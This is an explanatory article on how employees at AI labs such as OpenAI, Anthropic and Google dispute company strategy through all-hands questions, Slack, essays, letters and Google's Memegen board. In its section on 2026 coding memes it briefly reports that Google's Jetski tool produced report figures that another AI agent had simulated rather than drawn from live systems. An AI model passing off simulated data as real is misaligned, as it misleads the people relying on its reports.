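# How staff argue over strategy inside AI labs: memos, all-hands meetings and internal forums

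## How AI labs decide strategy and where staff can object

Staff at the leading AI companies often disagree with what their employers do, and much of the argument takes place at work, in front of colleagues. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta question executives at company meetings, post jokes about management on internal boards, argue in group chats, circulate essays, write privately to directors and sign letters. Each of these four companies is or contains a frontier lab, meaning a company or division that builds the most capable AI models.

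A strategy dispute is a disagreement over what an AI lab should build, release, sell, fund or support politically. Disagreements over pay or technical details, such as which of two training methods runs faster, don't count. One current strategy dispute is whether to keep training new models at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes researchers who wanted all new training halted and colleagues who trusted that people would always be able to control what they built. Another dispute is whether OpenAI's president should give a further $25 million to a political group that campaigns for the AI industry.

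Some complaints about work assignments can also be disputes over strategy. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt in June 2026 after Meta drafted elite engineers into labelling data. Putting expensive engineers on data labelling reflects a judgment about what will improve Meta's models, and an engineer who thinks that judgment is wrong is disputing strategy.

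Staff who share a view on a question of strategy form a faction, whether or not they have organised. They may not know of one another, which is one reason it matters where and how they can speak.

### Who takes the decisions

In the usual chain of command, a board of directors oversees the company and picks the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* starts from this arrangement to explain how the company departs from it. All four companies keep this chain, with differences at the top.

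According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. Current and former employees and investors together hold 47% of the shares, but those shares do not elect the board. Staff argue most about whether a model is safe enough to release, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes how OpenAI decides this. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, makes the decision. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still stop the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

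It is unclear how often the Foundation would use such powers against Altman. When the structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation's board and the company's had almost the same members, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors as largely deferring to Altman. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

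Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law obliges it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders, through a single special share, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. It is less clear who decides on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board.

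Anthropic's employees do get a vote of their own, on a few limited matters. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, it can come into play when the trust names one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct. The board's nominating committee may then refuse its approval and put the question to the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. That is real power, though of an odd kind. The employees vote on a person and not on a policy, and only if the committee asks them to. One of the committee's members is Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

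Google and Meta have no foundation or trust above the board. Google DeepMind is a division, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's management and ultimately to the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, has had similar control there. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named him as one of the sources of Anthropic's share structure. A researcher at Google or Meta who wants a different strategy has to persuade someone higher up.

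### Why leaders listen: voice and exit

Staff have almost no formal say over what a lab builds or when it releases it. Leaders sometimes give way anyway, and the usual explanation is that they cannot easily replace the people who object. Very few researchers can advance a frontier model. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the hiring contest of 2025. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

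In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for this situation. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up inside it, which he called voice. People who leave don't have to explain why, so a manager who sees five resignations may not know what went wrong. Speaking up gives managers more information, but they can easily ignore it.

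Hirschman was interested in how exit and voice interact. A threat to leave can make voice much stronger, because the manager has to weigh giving way against losing the objectors, allowing for the chance that they are bluffing. The threat works only if the objectors have somewhere to go and their going there would hurt the company. Once they leave, they can no longer object from inside. Hirschman worried in particular that the members who care most about quality leave first, so that an organisation loses its best critics just when it is getting worse. Loyalty slows this down, because people who feel attached to the organisation stay longer and complain harder before they give up.

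AI researchers fit the conditions unusually well. They can leave because rival labs want them, and many have a reason to stay and argue because they joined for the sake of a mission, at companies that began as idealistic research labs. The effect of equity is less clear. Shares give employees a stake in the company's future, but shares that vest over several years make leaving expensive. Curi listed favourable vesting terms among the perks of top researchers, which presumably means they forfeit less by leaving.

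The best-known test of a staff threat to leave came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had jobs for them. Altman was back as chief executive four days later, but investors were pressing for the same result, as Stokel-Walker noted, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed. Actually leaving has had more mixed results. Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they believed OpenAI was neglecting safety, and could then influence it only as competitors. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, he gave colleagues who had stayed something to rally around, and several endorsed his criticism.

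People disagree about how much this leverage achieves. Researchers told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson attributed the change to how fast the technology was advancing, and other sources said a political backlash would have moved executives anyway. A recruiter or customer support worker may object to the same plan for the same reasons as a researcher but have far less leverage. The company can also end the relationship, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it dismissed three employees over their alleged handling of sensitive information.

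### The channels

A channel is any established way for staff to express a view to colleagues or leaders. Seven kinds recur in the documented disputes. Several depend on Slack, a workplace messaging app whose chat rooms are also called channels. Former employees told The Information that everyone at OpenAI, then a company of 3,000, used Slack constantly to discuss their work, so staff there can start an argument about strategy in the same app.

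| Channel | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question session | Staff put questions to executives at an all-hands, a meeting to which the company invites every employee | Google's TGIF meetings |
| Meme board | Staff post captioned images and vote on one another's | Google's Memegen |
| Slack thread | Staff reply beneath a message or add a reaction, a one-click symbol with a visible count | OpenAI's June 2026 argument over political spending |
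| Staff essay | One employee makes a case at length and passes it round | "We have no moat", written at Google in 2023 |
| Chief executive's essay | The chief executive sets out a position, and staff respond | The document of three or four pages from which Dario Amodei speaks to Anthropic's staff every two weeks |
| Confidential memo | A senior employee writes privately to directors | Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo to members of OpenAI's board |
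| Signed letter | Staff put their names to a common demand, often in public | The 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition |

Unlike the others, the chief executive's essay starts at the top. It belongs with them because staff answer it and it often determines which questions they argue about next. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* that Amodei also has a Slack channel for replying to employees' questions.

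### Six properties of a channel

Channel design is the set of rules that determine who may post a complaint, who sees it, whether names appear, how the channel counts support, how long the post stays up, and who must answer.

Suppose the leaders of a lab with 2,000 employees plan to close a translation service and move its team to coding tools, and an engineer on that team thinks this is a mistake. Only managers may post in the Slack room where the plan was announced, so she writes her objection in a general discussion room. Any employee may join that room, but only 300 have, most of them engineers. Nobody from sales is there, so the people who know which customers would leave never see her post. She might have reached all 2,000 employees at an all-hands meeting, but only if someone had picked her question.

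Her name is on the post, and the manager who drew up the plan can read it. Posting anonymously would protect her from that manager, but it would also hide that she works on the translation service. Readers would want to know that because she understands the product and her own job is at stake.

Suppose 60 people add a thumbs-up to an employee's post in a channel of 300, at a company of 2,000. That is a fifth of the channel but 3% of the company, and either figure could be used in an argument about how much support she has. The other 240 people in the channel may disagree, not care, or have been on holiday. If the software also allowed votes against and 50 people cast one, a tool that displayed only the difference would show a score of 10. That would suggest little interest, even though 110 people felt strongly enough to vote and were almost evenly split. Sixty signatures on a letter would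 probably impress the leaders more than 60 thumbs-ups, since signing takes more thought and carries more risk. The 60 votes are also not fully independent, since researchers who ran experiments on online voting found that early votes can lead later voters to vote the same way.

If an employee posts a forecast about customers in a company chat, newer messages may push it off the screen by the next afternoon. If she writes it as an essay in the company's document system, a new employee can find it a year later and check it against what the customers did. But lawyers or journalists can also find the essay, and she may come to regret a sentence in it.

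Nobody has to answer her in Slack, and the leaders can wait until people stop posting in the thread. An executive on stage at an all-hands has to say something, even if only that the decision stands, and colleagues will judge the reply. None of the six properties requires the leaders to keep the translation service open.

### How outsiders know about these arguments

Companies rarely publish their internal quarrels, so outsiders learn of them from leaks, interviews and documents that come out in court. Wright's account of the clash over halting training relies on a report by the news site Axios, which drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, worked from internal Slack messages. Companies do volunteer some material, but selectively. Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of Anthropic's meetings, for example,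 comes from Amodei, who was explaining on a podcast how candid they are.

The publicly known disputes are a skewed sample. Someone who loses an argument over something they consider serious has a strong reason to call a reporter. A researcher who persuades a manager over lunch has no such reason and leaves nothing to leak. Slack probably also features more in the known history than it did in the disputes themselves, because people can screenshot written messages.

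Some made-up numbers show how large the distortion could be. Suppose a lab has 100 strategy disputes in a year and its leaders give way in 40 of them. Two of those 40 become public, because most end quietly, and so do 12 of the 60 refusals. An outsider who sees only these 14 disputes would conclude that staff win about one time in seven, when they actually win two times in five. The error could also run the other way, because the press may be more likely to report a president backing down than an executive brushing aside a question. Nobody can tell which error is larger without a count of the disputes that stayed inside the lab, so the known cases are much better evidence of how a channel works than of how often staff get their way.

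## Questions put to executives at all-hands meetings

Executives at an all-hands meeting have to answer questions on the spot, in front of the whole company. Examples include Dario Amodei's regular talks to Anthropic's staff and the meeting OpenAI's staff had with Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, in May 2026 during the argument over political spending. Google's meeting, TGIF (Thank God It's Friday), is by far the best documented, mostly because people keep leaking recordings of it.

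### How TGIF shrank

TGIF, Google's all-hands meeting, began when the company was small. Steven Levy, a journalist who sat in on several sessions while writing a book about Google, described them in a 2019 essay that MacSurfer carried. Over beer, teams showed unfinished work, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin answered any question. Staff learned about the Chrome web browser more than a year before its release, and nobody leaked it. This openness helped people who disagreed with a plan because they could object early, when it was far easier to change.

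Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, cut back the company-wide TGIF meetings in November 2019. In *Google moving away from weekly ‘TGIF’ company-wide meetings following leaks*, Li (2019) reports that Pichai told staff by email that TGIF would be monthly from 2020 and cover product and business strategy, with questions limited to each meeting's topics. Separate town halls would cover workplace issues. Li called the old meeting weekly, but Levy wrote that it had moved to every two weeks about a year earlier, so Pichai roughly halved the number of meetings.

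Pichai gave several reasons in the email. He said people were leaking the conversations after every TGIF in a coordinated effort, which made it hard to speak candidly. Only 25% of staff watched, compared with 80% ten years before. NDTV quoted him as writing that the meeting was "not working in its current form". Levy thought the leaks were the most telling reason, and added that Pichai had also mentioned time zones and the growing number of meetings inside product groups such as YouTube. The fall in viewing is a weaker argument than it looks, because Google had about 100,000 employees by then, so about 25,000 were still watching.

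Executives still discussed strategy with staff, but they now chose which parts. Levy took Pichai to be referring to recent objections from staff, including some to a search engine that Google was developing for China. That was a dispute over strategy, and under the 2020 rules staff could raise such a plan at TGIF only if executives had already put it up for discussion.

Facebook, now Meta, had recently faced similar trouble. Mark Zuckerberg took questions from staff every week, and someone leaked a recording of a July session to The Verge, which published all of it. After it came out, Zuckerberg streamed the next week's session to the public. As Levy pointed out, that made it a performance of an internal meeting. An executive who expects a recording to leak will choose words with investors and regulators in mind, as well as staff.

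### From a typed question to an answer

Until April 2024, Google employees used a tool called Dory to put questions to executives at TGIF, the company's all-hands meeting. Google's public help page describes the version for conferences and similar events, so the settings for TGIF may have differed. Employees usually typed in their questions before or during the meeting. At some events, the organisers read every question before anyone else could see it. They could reject a question that was off topic, revealed confidential information or broke the content rules, which ban profanity and mass solicitation, among other things.

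Colleagues could then give any question a thumbs up or thumbs down, comment on it, and sort the list by top or newest questions. Google advised users that a thoughtful question could help them make connections and stand out in a crowd, which suggests that askers' names normally appeared.

Pichai and the other executives usually took the questions with the most votes, according to Business Insider's *Google now uses AI to moderate internal town halls* (2024). Pichai sometimes read a question aloud and sometimes handed it to the executive responsible. The public ranking gave staff some leverage over which questions were taken, because anyone could see if executives skipped a top one, but no leverage over the quality of the answers. One employee told Business Insider that the wording of questions made no difference, since executives had been dodging them or answering vaguely for years.

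Google promised on its help page that speakers would follow up on questions and comments after the session, so a question that wasn't selected could still get a reply, at least in principle.

### Merged questions

Google replaced Dory in April 2024 with a tool named Ask. Employees still type their own questions, but AI now groups similar ones and writes a summary for each group. Colleagues can click on a summary to read the original questions, but they can vote only on the summaries, and executives answer the summaries.

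Several employees told Business Insider that this was too easy on leaders. One accused them of trying to keep "damaging context" from a larger audience and to avoid the specifics of individual questions. Another said that the AI worded everything very politely, whereas Google's staff had always been willing to be snarky, and that people missed the rawness. Some had largely given up on TGIF and rarely attended.

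A company spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings*, that staff had asked for leaders to cover more questions on a broader range of topics. The spokesperson said that summaries also reduced repetition and that executives still faced direct questions on tough issues.

To support this, Google said that fewer than 1% of employees asked a question through the TGIF tool in 2023, and that twice as many asked and voted after Ask arrived. Alphabet had just over 190,000 full-time staff at the end of 2022, so 1% would be about 1,900 people. Even if the number of askers did double, about 98% of the company still asked nothing. The increase may be real and welcome, but it has little bearing on the complaint, which was about what happens to questions after staff ask them.

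It is unclear whether Google was still running Ask in this form in 2025 and 2026. In August 2024 the spokesperson described the tool as experimental and said the company would keep changing it in response to feedback.

### What merging does to the ranking

Merging similar questions can keep a widely shared concern from losing because its votes are split. Suppose 1,000 employees have one vote each, and 300 vote for a question about when staff can try a new coding model. The other 700 are worried about a chatbot the company plans to launch next month, but seven colleagues have submitted slightly different versions of that question, and each version gets 100 votes. If the questions stay separate, the coding model comes first with 300 votes, although more than twice as many people care about the chatbot. Merging the seven versions puts the chatbot first with 700.

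That result depends on each person having only one vote. If people can vote for as many questions as they like, the order depends on how far down the list they read. The seven versions would overtake the coding question only if the 700 voted for more than three of them each, on average.

| Voting rule | Coding question | Chatbot questions | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, questions separate | 300 | 100 each | Coding |
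| One vote each, questions merged | 300 | 700 together | Chatbot |
| Many votes, questions separate, each chatbot voter backs two versions | 300 | 200 each | Coding |
| Many votes, questions separate, each chatbot voter backs all seven | 300 | 700 each | Chatbot, in all of the first seven places |

When everyone backs all seven versions of the same question, the more popular topic wins, but repeats fill the top of the list. Executives with time for five questions would hear the same one five times and never get to the one about the coding model, unless they skipped the repeats.

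Dory seems to have used the many-vote rule. On its help page, Google encouraged users to vote thumbs up or down on any question that interested them, and set no limit. Vote splitting was therefore probably a milder problem at TGIF than the one-vote example suggests, and repetition a worse one, which fits the reason the spokesperson gave. It is unclear from Google's page whether Dory subtracted votes against from votes for. If it did, a determined minority could have pushed an awkward question down the list.

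Merging questions can weaken their wording. Suppose the bluntest of the seven versions reads, "Our testers found that the chatbot gets one answer in five wrong. Why are we launching it next month?" The AI's summary reads, "How is leadership balancing speed and quality in the chatbot launch?" An executive can truthfully reply to the summary that both matter. Faced with the blunt version, the executive has to dispute the testers' figure, defend launching anyway or offer a delay, and an evasion would be obvious. Reading the blunt version out also tells the whole audience about the figure, which many of them won't have known. Under Ask, they would learn it only by clicking through.

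The vote count also loses information. The executives see 700 votes whether 600 of those voters wanted to hear about the testers' figure or only 50 did. Google could avoid most of this by pooling votes to pick the topic and then reading out the original question with the most votes, but Ask doesn't take votes on the original questions.

### December 2022: was ChatGPT a missed opportunity?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and at an all-hands the following week Google's staff wanted to know why Google had not released a similar chatbot first. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had kept largely in-house. According to Newsio (2022), one of the top-rated questions was whether this was "a missed opportunity".

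Pichai and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI work, answered that Google had similar technology but more to lose. ChatGPT had just passed a million users, while billions of people used Google's search engine and expected to trust it. Dean said that Google therefore faced far more "reputational risk" and was moving more cautiously than a small startup would. He said the models were not ready for a broad release because they made things up, and might tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. Pichai said that Google had a lot planned for 2023 and had to be both bold and responsible.

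Pichai also read out a question about how concerned he was by headlines declaring that Google search was dying, and what was behind them. He said that it was a good question, that he had read all the articles, and that people took what Google did for granted. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, was more forthcoming and told staff that users' expectations were changing and that Google had to step up.

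Dean's answer about ChatGPT was a good one because he gave a reason that staff could weigh for themselves and that was specific enough for events to test. Events tested it almost at once. By late January 2023, Google was running a "code red" project to respond to ChatGPT and trying out a chatbot, Apprentice Bard, on its own employees, as CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) reported. The LaMDA team was told in an internal memo that responding to ChatGPT now took precedence over other projects.

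There is little sign that the question caused the change. According to the memo, the new priority was a response to ChatGPT. Executives and staff were watching the same competitor, and Morgan Stanley, the investment bank, was already writing about the threat to Google's search business. At most, Pichai and Dean learned from the meeting, a week or so after ChatGPT appeared, that many employees were uneasy about waiting.

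### March 2023: "Bard is not search"

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. A demonstration included a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's share price fell by almost 9%. Staff called the announcement rushed and botched, and mocked it in memes. On 2 March, they got to question executives about it at the first companywide meeting since the announcement. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) draws on leaked audio and later became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case over Google search.

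Most of the top-rated questions on Dory were about Bard. One was why the first big application of large language models should be search, which exists to find true information, when the models are good at producing human-sounding text but poor at making sure that it is true. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied at once, "I just want to be very clear: Bard is not search." Krawczyk called it a creative companion, but said Google couldn't stop people from trying to use it like search and had built a feature named "Search It" for them. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of engineering for search, agreed that Bard and search were separate.

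The reply denied the objection's premise, which was hard to reconcile with Google's public statements. The company's February announcement had promised to bring the new AI into its products "starting with Search", and Raghavan had shown examples of Bard at a search event in Paris the same week. Several employees told Elias that the executives' inconsistent answers had left people more confused.

In another question, an employee said the demonstration had been demoralising and had sent the stock into a nosedive, and asked what had really happened. Pichai passed this to Krawczyk, who said that Bard had not launched and was still in testing. Pichai then added that Google had decided to give outside testers access and, because news of that could leak, had wanted to describe the product in its own words first. His answer explains the timing of the announcement but not the mistake in the demonstration.

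Pichai was more combative about a comment that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". He laughed and said he disagreed with the premise, since Google had worked on AI for a long time and spent more than any other company on AI research and development, but he granted that Google had to stay focused on users. Staff also asked why so many authors of a famous paper on AI architecture had left the company. Dean replied that people with those skills were in high demand everywhere, and Pichai said that some of the world's best researchers were in talks to join. Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, observed that Google had much more to lose than anyone else if people began taking their searches to chatbots, and that risk underlay many of the questions.

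The two meetings also show that top-rated questions reveal little about what staff as a whole want. A popular question in December implied that Google had been too slow, while a popular comment in March implied that it had been too hasty. Staff may have changed their minds after seeing the demonstration, or one faction may have wanted speed and another care, with each voting in greater numbers when events went against it. Google would need to know who voted each time to tell which explanation is right. Outsiders know even less, because the published accounts describe questions as top-rated without giving the number of votes.

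The distinction between Bard and search did not last. Five weeks later Pichai told the Wall Street Journal that people would "absolutely" be able to use large language models within Google search (Morris, 2023, *Google reportedly plans to add Bard AI to its search engine*). Reid had told the March meeting that Google had long used such models in search, so this was more a change of emphasis than a contradiction. By November 2026, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) described ordinary search and Google's two AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, as becoming a single product. The employee who doubted that search should be the first big use had raised a serious technical objection and won enough votes to put it to the chief executive, but Google went ahead anyway.

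### Questions since 2024

A meeting in May 2024, soon after Ask arrived, gives some support to Google's claim that hard questions still get through. Elias reported in *Google employees question execs over ‘decline in morale’ after unexpected earnings blowout* that staff asked what leaders would do about falling morale and growing distrust, and whether they were deliberately holding down pay because the job market had cooled. In one highly rated post about strategy, an employee complained of a disconnect between spending billions on share buybacks and dividends and reinvesting in AI and in retraining staff.

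Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, answered at such length that Pichai joked about a record for the longest TGIF answer. Porat said that buybacks did not replace investment in AI, and that the company could not just drain its cash, which stood at more than $100 billion. She also admitted that two years earlier Google had let its costs grow faster than its revenue, the kind of admission executives rarely made at these meetings. The exchange suggests that the tool did not let only soft questions through. However, the AI was already summarising questions for the forum, so the post about buybacks may have been one employee's own complaint or a digest of several, and a digest may have been milder than what people had typed.

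Google told Fortune that executives answered more than 20 questions at one meeting in October 2024, which fits the aim of covering more topics. If the meeting ran for an hour, each question got less than three minutes on average, hardly enough time for a real argument about strategy.

In 2025 discussion turned to what Google's AI spending meant for its staff. Pichai told an all-hands in July that companies usually respond to extraordinary investment by hiring heavily, but that this time Google had to get more done by becoming more productive. He argued that competitors would become more efficient in the same way, according to Slashdot's account. In November he warned staff that 2026 would be "intense" because of AI competition and pressure to meet cloud computing demand. TelecomLive's *‘You can’t rest…’* (2025) reported that he also addressed fears of an AI investment bubble.

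Wall Street analysts were debating the same thing. Most of the strategy questions known to have been put to executives at Google's meetings, about ChatGPT, the decline of search, the botched demonstration and now the bubble, were ones that investors and journalists were already asking. Executives would have had to deal with them anyway, so the effect of the staff's questions is hard to isolate. Reporters may pass over questions that only an insider would care about, and employees could have more influence with those.

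In the most recent documented case, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes to the teams at Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Eastmoney's *谷歌高管据悉上周召开“全员”会议以回应员工关切、解决AI部门重组问题* (2026) reports that executives held an all-hands the same week to respond to employees' concerns about the reorganisation. Those employees seem to have had a few days at most to argue, and the company was already committed to the changes, whereas the staff who heard about Chrome had more than a year before it reached the public.

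## Google's internal meme board

Google's staff can post a joke about a plan on Memegen, an internal message board, within minutes of hearing the news, without waiting for an all-hands meeting or hoping that executives pick their question. Two engineers, Colin McMillen and Jonathan Feinberg, built the board in October 2010. An employee picks or uploads an image, adds a caption and posts it under their work user name. Colleagues can then vote and comment on it.

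Votes largely determine who sees a meme. WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud* reported in 2024 that popular memes rose to the top of the board, while unpopular ones quickly dropped out of view. A junior engineer could therefore reach much of the company without a manager's approval if enough colleagues voted for the meme. It is unclear whether employees can see who voted for a meme, which would affect how freely they vote.

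The board has a potential audience of more than 180,000 people. In *Googlers poke fun at a policy against making election memes*, Langley compared it to a town square and thought it an effective way to gauge the mood of the workforce. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive, also praised it in his book *How Google Works* for letting staff have fun while criticising the company.

Christopher Fong, a former manager, told the New York Times that in the early years employees rushed to Memegen during TGIF. While Larry Page and Sergey Brin were still talking, staff posted their agreement or disagreement and voted on one another's posts. Employees were still doing this in 2024, under Sundar Pichai. Those whose questions weren't asked at the meeting could still criticize the answers to their colleagues on Memegen.

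### Changes to voting and moderation

In August 2019 Google introduced guidelines that banned trolling, name-calling and politics on all its internal boards and gave each board a moderator. The company said it wanted to curb incivility and that employees' first responsibility was the work they were hired to do.

Google moderators deleted at least two memes accusing Karan Bhatia, the company's policy chief, of misleading staff, according to Gallagher (2019), in *Some employees chafe as Google's new internal rules take hold*. Google had hired Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff to the US homeland security secretary, for a policy job, and Bhatia told staff that Taylor had played no part in separating migrant children from their parents. Employees posted the memes after BuzzFeed News published emails showing that Taylor had worked on talking points about detaining migrant children. One moderator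 explained that Google didn't allow personal attacks, including memes that "exist to humiliate" a colleague. A software engineer called the deletions censorship. The rule is hard to apply to arguments about strategy, because a plan is usually associated with a named executive, and staff can hardly accuse an executive of misleading them without making it personal.

In September 2020, Google decided to train the owners of discussion groups as moderators after employees flagged more posts as racist or abusive, according to HRKatha's *Google to ensure content moderation on internal message boards* (2020).

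The biggest change to voting followed arguments about the war in Gaza. Employees had been down-voting posts they disagreed with, which made those posts harder to find. In a February 2024 memo, Google's moderators called coordinated down-votes a "bullying tactic" and said that complaints about content had risen dramatically in the second half of 2023. Google planned to remove down-votes later that year, along with the figures showing how popular other people's memes were, citing staff feedback that down-votes made people feel bad and the figures made the board too competitive. More than 8,000 employees liked a post predicting that the changes would kill Memegen and claiming that this was the intention.

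Both the moderators and their critics had a case. If down-votes count, a few hundred organised opponents can bury a meme in its first hour, before thousands of people who would have liked it see it. Without down-votes, nobody can tell whether a post with 8,000 likes has 100 opponents or 20,000. Google does not seem to have carried out the whole plan, since people could still see thumbs-up totals in May 2026. It is unclear whether the thumbs-down survived.

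Google also barred political posts in 2024 and put a notice of the rule on the board. A spokesperson told Langley that staff had asked for changes to moderation and found political topics distracting. In September the company added a ban for anyone who broke the rule three times, according to *Google blocked political posts on internal message boards ahead of Election Day* (2024). Staff responded to the US election that November with memes about the rule, including a mock front page saying that nothing had happened all day.

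### February 2023: "rushed, botched, and myopic"

Google announced Bard a few weeks after saying it would lay off 12,000 people. In one popular meme, an employee captioned a serious picture of CEO Sundar Pichai "Dear Sundar, the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic" and asked him to return to a long-term outlook. Business Insider's *Google employees are internally mocking the company's Bard AI chatbot announcement* (2023), which relied on CNBC's reporting, described other popular posts that showed Google's logo in a dumpster fire or called senior managers "comically short sighted". One employee noted that the layoffs had lifted the share price by 3% and the Bard presentation had cut it by at least 9%. HotHardware's *Google Employees Slam CEO For Rushed Dumpster Fire Reveal* reported that another gave Pichai and the leadership the lowest rating on Google's staff appraisal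 scale.

The "Dear Sundar" meme got many upvotes, but it is hard to know what people were voting for because the caption covered both the layoffs and the Bard launch. Some voters may have been furious about the layoffs and indifferent to Bard. Others may have wanted Bard launched just as soon but with a better demonstration, or not wanted a chatbot at all. The caption ended by asking for a long-term outlook, which could mean holding Bard back until it was reliable or releasing it early to start learning from users.

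One caption did contain an argument. Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023) quoted an employee who wrote that rushing Bard out in a panic had "validated the market's fear about us". On this view, the rush was itself harmful because it signalled to investors that Google felt threatened. A colleague could have replied in the comments that investors were already worried and that silence would have worried them more, but people scrolling through the board would have seen only the caption and its votes.

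A Google spokesperson said publicly that Bard's factual error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that outside testers were starting that week. Google did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked about the memes. Pichai had to answer the same complaint three weeks later at the March all-hands.

### May and June 2026: memes about AI coding tools

In April 2026 Pichai said that AI was generating 75% of Google's new code. Landymore points out in *While Google's CEO Pumps Up AI, Its Actual Employees Are Disgusted* that Pichai was careful to add that engineers approved the code. Many of those engineers were unhappy with this, judging by memes that employees gave to the technology news site 404 Media.

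On 13 May an employee posted a picture of Barbie dancing beside a haunted-looking Robert Oppenheimer. Barbie represented someone submitting a code change after "vibe coding" (having AI write the code from loose instructions) on a massive scale, and Oppenheimer represented the people who had to review it. The post got more than 160 thumbs up. The next day someone posted a screenshot of Jetski, Google's internal AI coding tool. A user had asked for the source of the figures in a report, and Jetski's output said that a second AI agent had simulated them instead of taking them from live systems. More than 400 people upvoted the post. On 19 May, as Google opened its annual developer conference, I/O, an employee edited an image of the stage to show the company announcing "entirely new ways to slop".

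One employee estimated that staff had shared "high hundreds / thousands" of anti-AI memes over the past year. The employee said dozens of new ones appeared each week, with spikes after product announcements, model updates and Jetski failures. The reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, had seen dozens of the memes but could not confirm the total.

An engineer told Maiberg that the underlying complaint was that AI had made writing code fast, so the delays had moved to everything afterwards, including testing, builds and human review. Suppose an engineer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. In an eight-hour day, the engineer finishes two changes and the colleague spends two hours reviewing them. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the engineer finishes eight changes and the colleague spends the whole day reviewing them. Reviews take even longer if the changes are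 bigger or if nobody, including the nominal author, understands the code.

Pichai's figure and the engineers' complaint can therefore both be right. The 75% measures how much of the code AI writes, while the engineers object to how much work it leaves for them. The same engineer also told Maiberg in an interview about pressure to exaggerate how long projects would have taken without AI, which the memes would probably not have revealed. If that pressure is widespread, it matters more for strategy than anything in the memes, because leaders would be judging the tools by inflated estimates of the time saved.

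A Google spokesperson replied that the company encouraged engineers to test and criticise its tools, used their feedback to improve them, and considered it critical to keep humans in the loop. The spokesperson then asked to change the statement slightly, dropping the words about humans in the loop, according to a note by Maiberg that Willison (2026) quoted. The reason is unclear. Those words came closest to addressing the engineers' complaint, since the reviewers are the humans in the loop, but even the original statement offered no way to reduce their workload.

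### What leaders can learn from a popular meme

Staff can make a meme in minutes and vote for one in a second, so a shared mood can become visible within hours, even to executives who otherwise hear mostly from the managers below them. Memes can occasionally supply evidence too, as when the Jetski screenshot gave the tool's developers a specific failure to investigate.

Leaders can learn much less about what staff want done. An engineer who voted for the Barbie meme might have wanted smaller code changes, more reviewers, a better tool or a limit on AI-written code. These remedies require very different resources, and someone would have to argue for one of them outside the meme board.

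The vote totals are also a poor measure of staff opinion. The 400 votes for the Jetski meme came from about 0.2% of the workforce, and even the 8,000 likes for the post about killing Memegen came from little more than 4%. Nobody outside Google knows how many people saw either post. Some people probably voted because a joke was funny or already popular. The people who post may not be typical of staff. Zarya (2017) wrote in *These Memes Show How Google Employees Responded to the Anti-Diversity Memo* that most of them had historically been white men. Complaints also make better jokes than praise, so engineers who are happy with Jetski have less to post.

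Changes in the number of memes over time may be more informative than the total, which is a poor guide to the company as a whole. If roughly the same people use the board each month, a sudden rise in memes about one tool probably means something has gone wrong with it.

### Whether a meme has changed a decision

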